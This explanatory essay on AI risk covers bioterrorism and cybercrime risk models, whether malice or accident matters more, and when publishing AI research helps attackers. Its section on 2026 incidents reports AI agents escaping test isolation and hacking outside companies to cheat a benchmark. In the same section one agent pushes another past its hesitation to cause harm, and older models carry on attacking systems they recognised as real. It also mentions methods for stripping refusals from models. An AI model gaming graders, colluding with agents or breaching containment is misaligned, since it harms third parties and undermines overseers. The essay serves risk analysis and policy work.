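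In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used the survey, interviews and past cases to build a more detailed version of the simple formula. His model covers only individuals and very small groups, and starts with the number of people worldwide with the relevant education and money. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. A final term gives the number of deaths.

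Righetti then imagined a future AI system that enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helped attackers plan. (Hong and colleagues' trial found no such improvement with the models of mid-2025.) His estimates, before any new safeguards, were:

| | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
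| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack, per year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack. He puts the chance that an attack would start an epidemic at about 20 per cent. His figures therefore imply an attack with a working virus about once in 130 years without the AI system, and about once in 19 years with it.

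The ranges are so wide that the low end of the range with AI is the same as the central estimate without it. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures of 0.1 per cent without the AI system and 0.6 per cent with it. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but they were not fully independent, because they had Righetti's report and were estimating the terms of his model.

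The weakest term is the share of capable people who would try. Righetti rates the public evidence for it as low and notes that security services may have better data. His central estimates are about 3 in 10 million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and a tenth of that for graduates. In the AI scenario, he doubles the rate for graduates and for people without degrees. No one can check these numbers against experience because there have been almost no cases.

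His model also treats attackers as random draws from the population, which Brown and Cox would dispute. Righetti knows of their criticism and of the long argument over quantifying terrorism, and he responds by keeping the model simple, publishing its assumptions and asking people who disagree to supply their own figures. He also points to research in which forecasters showed promise on questions without good historical data, whereas Brown and Cox cite earlier research to argue that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. Treating attackers as random is more defensible for isolated individuals than for an organisation that studies its enemy's defences. The model can reasonably help decide whether the danger is large enough to justify expensive safeguards. It is much less suited to choosing between two safeguards, because an attacker could avoid whichever one the company bought.

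An adversary's willingness to use AI is uncertain, as is their willingness to attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. If that is right, a count of everyone who could benefit from a model greatly overstates N. But chatbots are also cheap and easy to use. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that the group had used leading AI models in its operations since 2023. One former commander said the models were attractive because trial and error can kill you. The uses they described fall far short of a catastrophe, and the interviews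 can't establish how much the models helped, but they make it hard to assume that terrorists will ignore AI.

Cybercrime is easier to study because there is so much of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with attackers who use little or no AI. Analysts estimate how many there are, how often each one attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Experts then estimate how each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given score on a test, giving ranges because they are uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them to produce a range of possible values for the total damage.

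*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of this general kind, each for a different attack scenario. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase, so AI seemed to increase both the number and the quality of attacks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which is evidence against the common assumption that it is mainly dangerous in the hands of novices. The paper calls its results tentative. They depend on experts' opinions about how a test score translates into crime, and the AI systems they describe are no longer the best available.

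Some analysts still prefer to describe risk in words rather than numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict outside the great powers is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. It reports moderate confidence that AI will help attackers plan and low confidence that AI will help them coordinate. Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they can't show whether the harm would double or rise by 1%, which a government would want to know when deciding what to spend.

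All these estimates leave out attacks that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025) call this the central limitation of current risk analysis, because analysts can't assign a probability to an event that isn't on their list. They also warn against inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. This should help, but the list will never be complete, because an intelligent attacker has a reason to look for scenarios that are missing from it.

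### Predictions that could prove wrong

The Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism is a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and ask what caused it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major attack may occur, worded so that events could prove them wrong. This helps because probabilities for rare events are hard to check. If someone puts the risk at 1 per cent a year and nothing happens for a decade, the estimate could have been right or five times too high.

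The study counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, as co-author Stephen Casper explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. They are far lower than the forecasting survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths, so the two sets of forecasts are not comparable.

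Casper thinks the likely kinds of harm are fairly easy to predict, since companies and government institutes already concentrate on biological, chemical and cyber attacks. He also expects that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This fits an adversary who chooses, because someone who can get similar help from a well-guarded model and a poorly guarded one has no reason to struggle with the well-guarded one.

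He is less definite about timing. He says that something will eventually happen, and that the trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if they aren't here already, but that it is hard to say when a particular danger will arrive. His caution about timing is reasonable, because outsiders can test which tools are easiest to use, which partly determines what an attacker chooses, but they usually can't see what determines when an attacker will act.

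Casper's prediction about the model could still be hard to test. If a terrorist used a closed model successfully, people might conclude from the attack itself that the model's safeguards were poor, and the prediction would seem correct whatever had happened. To avoid this, somebody would have to rate the leading models' safeguards before the attack.

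## Should deliberate construction weigh more than accident?

In 2015 Yampolskiy called intentional malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety, although he noted that most work in the field concerned poor design. He thought deliberately malevolent systems would be the most dangerous kind of AI and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can add every other kind of flaw.

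This argument is about worst-case severity. A malicious engineer could build on purpose anything a careless engineer with the same resources might build by accident, so the worst deliberate system is at least as bad as the worst accidental one. But ranking the two risks requires likelihood as well as severity, and Yampolskiy doesn't estimate how likely either is. As a hypothetical example, if a deliberate catastrophe would kill ten times as many people as an accidental one but were 20 times less likely, the accidental one would have twice the expected harm.

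Malicious builders rarely have the resources of the few large companies that own the most capable systems. Those companies don't want a catastrophe, but an accident at one of them would involve a stronger model than almost any criminal could build. Deliberately harmful AI could therefore do less damage in practice than an accident, even if it could be worse in theory, except where a state builds it.

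### Counting risks

In the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues classified 35 per cent of the risks as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and the rest had no clear statement of intent. These equal shares are almost no guide to how dangerous deliberate or accidental causes are.

Each entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository is a category of risk from a published framework. A nuisance counts as much as a pandemic, and a risk that ten frameworks mention can count ten times. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the latest version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. This raised the total by roughly an eighth without a matching increase in actual danger. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks mentioned risks from interactions between AI agents, which became one of the main dangers of 2026.

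"Intentional" also has an unusual meaning in the repository. It covers any harm that is an expected outcome of people or an AI pursuing a goal, even if no one is malicious. Under this definition, a company that automates its call centre and expects to dismiss the staff causes intentional harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and recommend assessing both.

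### Asking experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, read one another's reasons and revised their estimates. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something such as democracy.

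| Risk | If current practice continues | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whatever the cause of harm | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |

On average, the experts thought malicious people were slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than misaligned AI, but the difference is too small to justify much emphasis. The 95 per cent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which includes the central estimate for misalignment. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so the two figures come partly from different people.

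The weapons category is also much broader than deliberate construction. It includes criminals who ask a finished model for help and armies that buy autonomous weapons, so the figure for people who build or retrain a harmful AI must be lower. The misalignment category covers only one kind of accident. The percentages look high, perhaps because a single cyberattack could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. The percentages weakly support putting malice slightly ahead, but they don't support treating it as the most important problem in the field. The experts also answered before the accidents of 2026.

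### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they gained access to it and broke into Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the event as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

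The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. The agents searched other companies' systems for answers. Many already had the answer but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

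The intrusion looked like a crime to Hugging Face, which had already reported it to law enforcement when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part. The company did not know whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its refusals bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, and both guesses were wrong. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the investigation later said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

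The agents also worked together as a criminal gang might. Some looked for weaknesses, others for credentials, and others coordinated the work. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do real harm to an outside company's systems. Another then posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Yampolskiy anticipated something like this in his 2015 paper. Among the dangers that arise without anyone's malice, he listed groups of AIs that become dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

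OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Fortune reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says that an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what was happening. The independent investigation therefore left out the period when OpenAI could most easily have prevented the attack.

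OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. In one case, malicious software that Claude published ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

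Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and it found no evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. This is convincing for the run in which its newest model realised that the target was real and stopped, but less so for the four runs in which an older model recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. In two of those four runs, the model reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

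Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Fortune reports that Irregular had accidentally given the Meta model internet access too. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who collects such cases on his weblog, quotes a report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during another Irregular test. The same contractor was involved in all three cases, so the failures are not independent. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which an agent found its own way out.

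These accidents show that an attack can happen without anyone intending it. They also provide a rate, which the evidence on malice lacks. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved such an accident, and Anthropic could calculate this because it had records of every run. At that rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect a few such events.

But the accident rate will change if Anthropic fixes its test environments, and it would be unwise to treat such accidents like pump failures. OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using to exchange messages, and within days the agents found another way to use it. A capable agent that is stuck on a task searches for a weak point. Methods for assessing adversaries, who choose their actions, may therefore suit some accidents better than the failure rates engineers use.

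The accidents are much weaker evidence about severity. As far as the companies have disclosed, nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. In the OpenAI case, this was partly because the agents' goals were so limited. Hugging Face found no sign that its public models had been altered, but people who meant harm could have used the same access to wreck its systems or tamper with the models that others download from it. This supports Yampolskiy's position, since bad intent makes the same intrusion worse.

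### Where the two causes meet

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, separate misuse from misalignment but expect most real cases to combine several causes. For example, a malicious person might corrupt a model's training and so create a system that its developer can't control.

People who deliberately build harmful AI can also lose control of it. If the Russian freelancers' drones misidentified friendly equipment as the enemy's and attacked it, the attack would be an accident, even though the freelancers built the drones as weapons.

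An accident can also give attackers a weapon. After the July intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had driven it. Anyone who had stolen those weights first would have had a model with a proven ability to break into companies. Theft may become unnecessary, because OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In July no person was giving the orders, but a malicious person who gained access to the message board might have been able to give them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, points out that personal AI agents connected through email and shared documents would have the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Its victims would need much the same defences whether somebody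 had released it or it had started by mistake.

Some precautions work against both deliberate construction and accident. OpenAI is isolating its test systems more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and tightening control over its model weights. These measures would hinder a thief or a disloyal employee as well as a misbehaving agent. Anthropic believes the misuse safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the tests. It had left them off to measure what the model could do without them.

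### Where the remedies differ

Containment depends on who is running the system. A company that wants to avoid accidents keeps its agents off the internet, but someone who has built an AI to attack companies will connect it straight away. The only useful containment is then whatever other people control, such as the victim's network or a hosting company's servers. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, which also stops any later intruder who tries them.

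Alignment research has the same limit. OpenAI blames the intrusion partly on four patterns of behaviour: cheating to gain rewards, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It can train its models against all four, but a criminal has no reason to do so and would probably regard persistence and teamwork as advantages. Better alignment might give criminals a more obedient tool. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had made clear which systems it was allowed to attack. Such instructions are easy to write, but they don't help against a person who wants the attack.

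The measures that work best against malicious people do little about accidents. Checking customers' identities would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI was running them. The threat of prison deters some criminals but not a model, although fines and lawsuits might make its developer more careful.

People also behave very differently after an accident. A criminal would have hidden the intrusion and kept using it, whereas OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly the next day. Anthropic likewise informed two organisations that had not noticed anything wrong.

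### How the rules treat intent

Anyone writing rules for AI developers has to decide which harms are bad enough to count and whether it matters who intended them. The answers in three current documents are quite different.

| Document | How bad the harm must be | Where intent comes in |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | No fixed number; large-scale effects on health, safety, rights or society | Risks from enabling attackers and risks from loss of control are mostly in separate categories |
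| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The law lists kinds of conduct by the model and does not require anyone to have intended the harm |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capability levels ignore intent, but safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models are separate |

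The EU code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The definition of cyber offence emphasises help to malicious actors. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's July intrusion was a cyberattack with no malicious actor, so an assessor who followed these categories closely might consider it only under loss of control.

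California's SB 53 covers a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The crimes are cyberattacks and conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The July intrusion fits this description, though it did far too little damage to count as a catastrophe. GTG-1002's espionage fits less well, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. On this reading, the law applies more readily to a cyberattack that nobody supervises than to one that spies direct.

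OpenAI's framework starts from what a model can do, for instance in biology or hacking, and then requires protection against both malicious users and the model itself. This avoids having to guess what would cause a disaster. However, a model at the framework's "High" level generally needs those safeguards only before release, and the model behind the July intrusion was never meant for release. The "Critical" level requires them during development too.

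All three documents place the duty on developers and assume they are willing to carry it out. A malicious developer would not write an honest risk assessment, and many would fall outside the rules anyway. SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, vastly more than a drone needs to recognise vehicles. The malicious people these rules guard against are therefore mostly customers or thieves, which leaves those who deliberately build harmful AI to the criminal law.

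The threshold for a catastrophe affects whether malice or accident looks more important. A small terrorist group could cause fifty deaths. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, and very few malicious builders could cause one. Two assessors could agree on every fact and still rank malice and accident in opposite orders because they define catastrophe differently.

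### Choosing a priority

The best argument for prioritising malice is that malicious people aim for damage, adapt to defences and conceal what they have done. People pursuing some aim also caused most of the recorded harm from AI misuse. If researchers still neglect deliberate construction as much as Yampolskiy thought in 2015, extra work on it might achieve more than extra work on accidents.

A reason to prioritise accidents is that they happen inside the organisations with the strongest models, sometimes before customer safeguards are in place. Those organisations can also be persuaded or compelled to fix the problem, so the same effort may prevent more harm. They may still have to be compelled because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer who slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

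Neither argument supports ranking one cause above the other in general. The evidence on likelihood is too weak to show which is more likely, and the argument about severity applies only to a builder with resources that few malicious people have. It makes more sense to estimate the two risks separately for each kind of harm, because they call for different remedies. Someone then has to review the estimates together. Otherwise, people assessing accidents will overlook theft of the model's weights, and people assessing either risk may undervalue a precaution that reduces both, such as tighter control of weights.

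Whether malice or accident should come first depends on the harm and on who has to act. A developer planning next week's tests of hacking agents should worry first about an accident. A government deciding whether to screen orders for synthetic DNA should worry first about malice, because someone trying to make a pathogen has to order the parts deliberately.

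## When does publishing AI research help attackers more than defenders?

Researchers who showed how cheaply anyone could remove a model's refusals warned developers that the refusals were weak, but they also told everyone else. Such a publication can create an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

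Harmful information can be as specific as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. It can also be a general idea, such as using fission to power a bomb. A trained physicist who heard that this was possible might work out the rest alone. Even public information can become more dangerous when somebody draws attention to it. An attacker has to find out which of the many ways to do harm would work, and defenders who openly debate their worst weakness do part of that search for him.

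So publishing information can do harm even if it was already public. But secrecy can also attract attention. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a book that Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom set out only to catalogue these hazards. A researcher deciding whether to publish also needs to estimate how common and serious they are and weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, which Bostrom did not do.

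### Comparing the two effects

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for assessing whether publishing a piece of research would cause more misuse than it prevents. The framework leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, so a researcher could accept that a paper helps attackers more than defenders and still have good reason to publish it.

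Publication helps attackers less if they could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Researchers often add that another team will soon publish the same result, but Shevlane and Dafoe say this shouldn't count. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every team could use the next one as an excuse. However, if a rival will publish next month, a team that holds back protects people only until then. The advice is more useful to conferences and funders, which can set rules for many teams.

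A paper helps attackers only if they can find it, understand it, and supply whatever skills and equipment it doesn't provide. Defensive research can help them too, because a description of a detection system may show them what to avoid.

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use its findings but not skilled enough to have discovered them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps experts who had nearly reached it. Code helps less capable people, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper, and model weights help people who can't afford to train the model. A team can change who benefits by publishing one part and withholding another.

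Defenders benefit from published research if it contains something new to them that they can apply. They also need enough people to work on a solution, a solution that works, and a way to get it to everyone at risk.

### A software flaw and a faked voice

The answer can be very different for a researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program and one who finds a better way to imitate voices. Criminals could use the voice method to phone a company's staff while posing as its chief executive. By 2019, criminals had already used AI-generated speech to impersonate a chief executive.

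| Question | Flaw in a program | Faked voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some skilled groups would, but most fraudsters would not |
| Can they apply it? | Easily, if someone publishes working code | Easily, if someone publishes a finished tool |
| Is there a good defence? | Yes, a patch usually removes the flaw completely | Only a partial one, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
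| How fast does the defence spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because many people have to change their habits |

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. A published technique for imitating voices may help attackers for years. Staff could stop trusting familiar voices on the phone, but that would make ordinary business harder.

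Flaws in physical objects can be as hard to fix as habits. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that only replacing the whole system of locks would fully fix the problem, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security, where a fix can reach every user over the internet, but locks have to be physically replaced.

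Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have mistakenly applied arguments from computer security to their own field. When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, in 2019, critics and rival teams argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to study the threat. These arguments are often sound for software flaws, but AI automates things that people do, such as speaking and writing, so its misuse more often exploits trust between people, which can't be patched like software.

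Software that detects AI-generated speech or text gives only partial protection, because attackers can adjust their systems to evade it. Detecting faked voices might also require a company to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people. The defenders may also be large technology companies such as Facebook, whose many AI researchers could have made the discovery themselves. In that case, a small gang learns much more from publication than the companies do.

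Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't say how large the fraction is, and their evidence consists of examples. Publishing some AI research is quite similar to publishing a software flaw. If someone publishes a way past the filters on a closed model, its developer can change the filters for every customer at once. Publishing a way to strip refusals from downloaded weights is less similar, because the developer can't recall the copies.

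The comparison also depends on an assumption from 2020 that software patches arrive before attackers do. AI agents can now carry out much of an intrusion, which probably gives the owners of unpatched computers less time to install patches. If so, the customs of computer security may have become riskier even within that field.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers using the framework assess a line of research and what it is likely to lead to, rather than a single paper. For example, some people thought GPT-2 was harmless, noting that its text was hard to steer towards a chosen subject, but later models soon began to overcome that weakness.

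### The paper on malevolent AI

In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy published "Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence". They had found hundreds of papers on making AI safe and none on designing it to do harm. They argued that hackers and experts in computer security benefit from publishing attacks as well as defences, and that AI safety needed the same exchange. But they left out any design details that would be "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable".

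The rule contains much of Shevlane and Dafoe's later framework. Usefulness corresponds to whether attackers can apply the knowledge, obviousness to whether they would have it anyway, and a quick fix to whether a defence exists and spreads in time. The rule excludes a detail only if it meets all three conditions, so an author can still discuss a dangerous subject in general terms, which is a sensible default for a paper on malice.

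Its conditions are harder to apply than they look. Something obvious to an AI researcher may be new to a member of a cult, and readers in the Goldilocks zone by definition would not have thought of it themselves. Repeating an obvious idea can also draw attention to it. An existing fix may take years to reach everyone. Pistono and Yampolskiy partly address this by asking researchers to publish solutions before releasing problematic source code.

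The more serious fault is that the rule is based only on what attackers gain. A weakness that nobody can fix quickly may be the one that most needs many people to work on it. Methods for retraining a model to stop refusing requests were useful to criminals, were not obvious to everyone and had no quick fix, so applying the rule strictly would have kept them secret. Developers might then have gone on trusting refusals, and fewer people would have had a reason to test alternatives such as filtering the training data.

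The 2016 paper seems to have been safe to publish. Much of its advice is general, such as that a malevolent builder would benefit from secrecy and a lack of expert oversight. This might inform legislators, but a capable builder would hardly need to be told. The title is more questionable because it presents the paper as a how-to guide, which attracts readers who want one.

Researchers still make similar compromises. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examines how people can influence the sources that AI search services cite. It justifies publication partly by arguing that businesses already sell such manipulation, while defenders lack the measurements they need to set priorities. The researchers will not release the templates and tools they used. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) withholds some operational details but presents enough evidence for other scientists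 to examine the threat. The researchers also disclosed the results to the Canadian government. Both papers withhold the parts that would save an attacker the most work, which is a better way to decide what to withhold than judging how alarming the subject sounds.

### Silence to protect funding

The senior researchers who raised concerns about the 2016 paper were worried about funding, and Yampolskiy doesn't report that any of them thought it would help a criminal. He also doesn't name them, so readers can't check whether they had other reasons.

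Yampolskiy lists a view he calls "Keep it Quiet" among the biased objections to work on AI risk. People who hold it fear that public discussion will bring regulation or another "AI winter", a period in which money and enthusiasm for AI dry up. Losing funding could do harm if it stopped useful research. That is a reason to protect the field's budget, but it doesn't affect whether a paper endangers anyone.

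An editor can often tell whether an objector fears an attack or a loss of funding by asking what the paper should remove. An objector who fears an attack can point to a dangerous detail and should be satisfied when it is gone. If the worry is funding, the objection is to the subject itself, however harmless the details, and the objector may not mind a more dangerous paper that makes the field look impressive.

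*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a formal procedure for deciding claims about information hazards, along with four levels of disclosure designed to reconcile openness with both information hazards and commercial confidentiality. Treating hazards and confidentiality as separate reasons for secrecy should make it harder for a company to pass one off as the other. The procedure would help only if the people running it had no stake in the outcome.

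### One mistaken team is enough

Researchers who care only about the common good can still publish too much. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, so the others' caution makes no difference.

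The formula for many independent attackers also applies to well-meaning teams whose errors are independent. Suppose five teams could each release a harmful result, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the release safe. All five judge correctly 59 per cent of the time, so the chance that at least one releases the result is 41 per cent. With ten teams, it is 65 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay. One of their real examples is Thomas Austin, who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have imported them, but one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm was enough.

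Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become reluctant enough to cancel out the group's bias towards action. The teams can share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting, in case it is the most optimistic. They can also follow an existing law or custom, or the result of a vote, even if they still disagree with it.

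The effect of a vote is easy to calculate. Suppose that each of the five teams also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a beneficial release to be harmful:

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a beneficial result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any team can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any team can block it | 0.001% | 41% |

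The bottom row shows the same curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues identify it in bodies where one member can veto a decision, such as the United Nations Security Council. A safety committee that gave every member a veto would block a lot of useful research, even if all its members were conscientious.

A majority vote does well here because the teams' errors are independent. If all five teams relied on the same mistaken assessment, they would vote the same way and the vote wouldn't correct the mistake. The teams also can't vote on a secret without sharing it. Competing laboratories want credit and customers too, so they may not vote solely on what is good for everyone.

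*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a compulsory system that would also apply to competitors. High-risk organisations and researchers would have to submit their results to an authority, which would check them for restricted research before publication. The United States already classifies nuclear weapons designs by default and can forbid publication of patent applications that affect national security. The authority could stop a single team from publishing dangerous research that the team had wrongly judged safe, but any mistakes the authority made would affect everyone it regulates.

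The formula also leaves out the progress that conformity can prevent. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. If he had imagined a vote among the officials with access to the documents, he would probably have kept quiet. A wider vote that included the public might have favoured the leak, but he could not have held one without revealing what the papers contained.

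*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, from loyalty to their friends to the threat of prison, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress in almost every field. It accepts the need for caution about weapons technology but says the harms of that technology are widely understood. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the pressure to conform is weaker in modern science than it once was, because science rewards originality and being first.

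The post is right about most research but less convincing about AI, where capable people disagree about which results are dangerous. The case for conformity is strongest when a release could do severe harm, nobody can reverse it, and several independent teams are close to the same result, but few AI papers meet all three conditions.

### What secrecy costs

Withholding research makes it harder to check. Navaie examined ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is small enough that the true share could be as high as 28 per cent. Even 28 per cent would be low for a field whose claims may affect whether a dangerous system goes into use. Citing an information hazard also gives researchers a respectable excuse for hiding weak evidence.

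When AI research is kept secret, someone still has access to it, usually a large company or a government. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are doing, which helps hold them accountable. Pistono and Yampolskiy go much further, arguing that closed source code, protected by trade secrecy or "national security", gives a malevolent developer ideal cover.

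They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The principle concerns how to design a defence, so it does not conflict with their decision to withhold details. A locksmith should build locks that resist burglars who have seen the plans, but this does not mean he should publish the weaknesses of locks already on people's doors.

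Secrecy slows defence most when outsiders have something to contribute. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, contrasts open-source software with minefields. Outside programmers can find and fix flaws in public code, but an army that published the location of its mines would learn little in return. Research on safeguards is more like open-source software. The inventors of seven defences against tampering had published them, which allowed Hossain and colleagues to show that the defences failed.

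*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which considers AI systems that carry out research, suggests that openness may not favour defenders against biological risks. It proposes forms of structured access that let approved scientists work with such systems while limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities. This would preserve some scrutiny, but whoever grants approval would also decide who can provide it.

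### When safety research is what people misuse

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue against giving safety research the benefit of the doubt, which it is more likely to get than other research. They claim that methods for making a model refuse dangerous requests are also methods for censorship and manipulation. A government that can train a model not to explain bombs can use the same technique to stop it discussing a massacre. The paper won an award at the conference, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an announcement from their university in Munich.

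Every kind of safeguard can also be used for censorship. A censor can filter political facts out of the training data, train an existing model to prefer approved opinions or, most easily, change the model's standing instructions and filter its answers.

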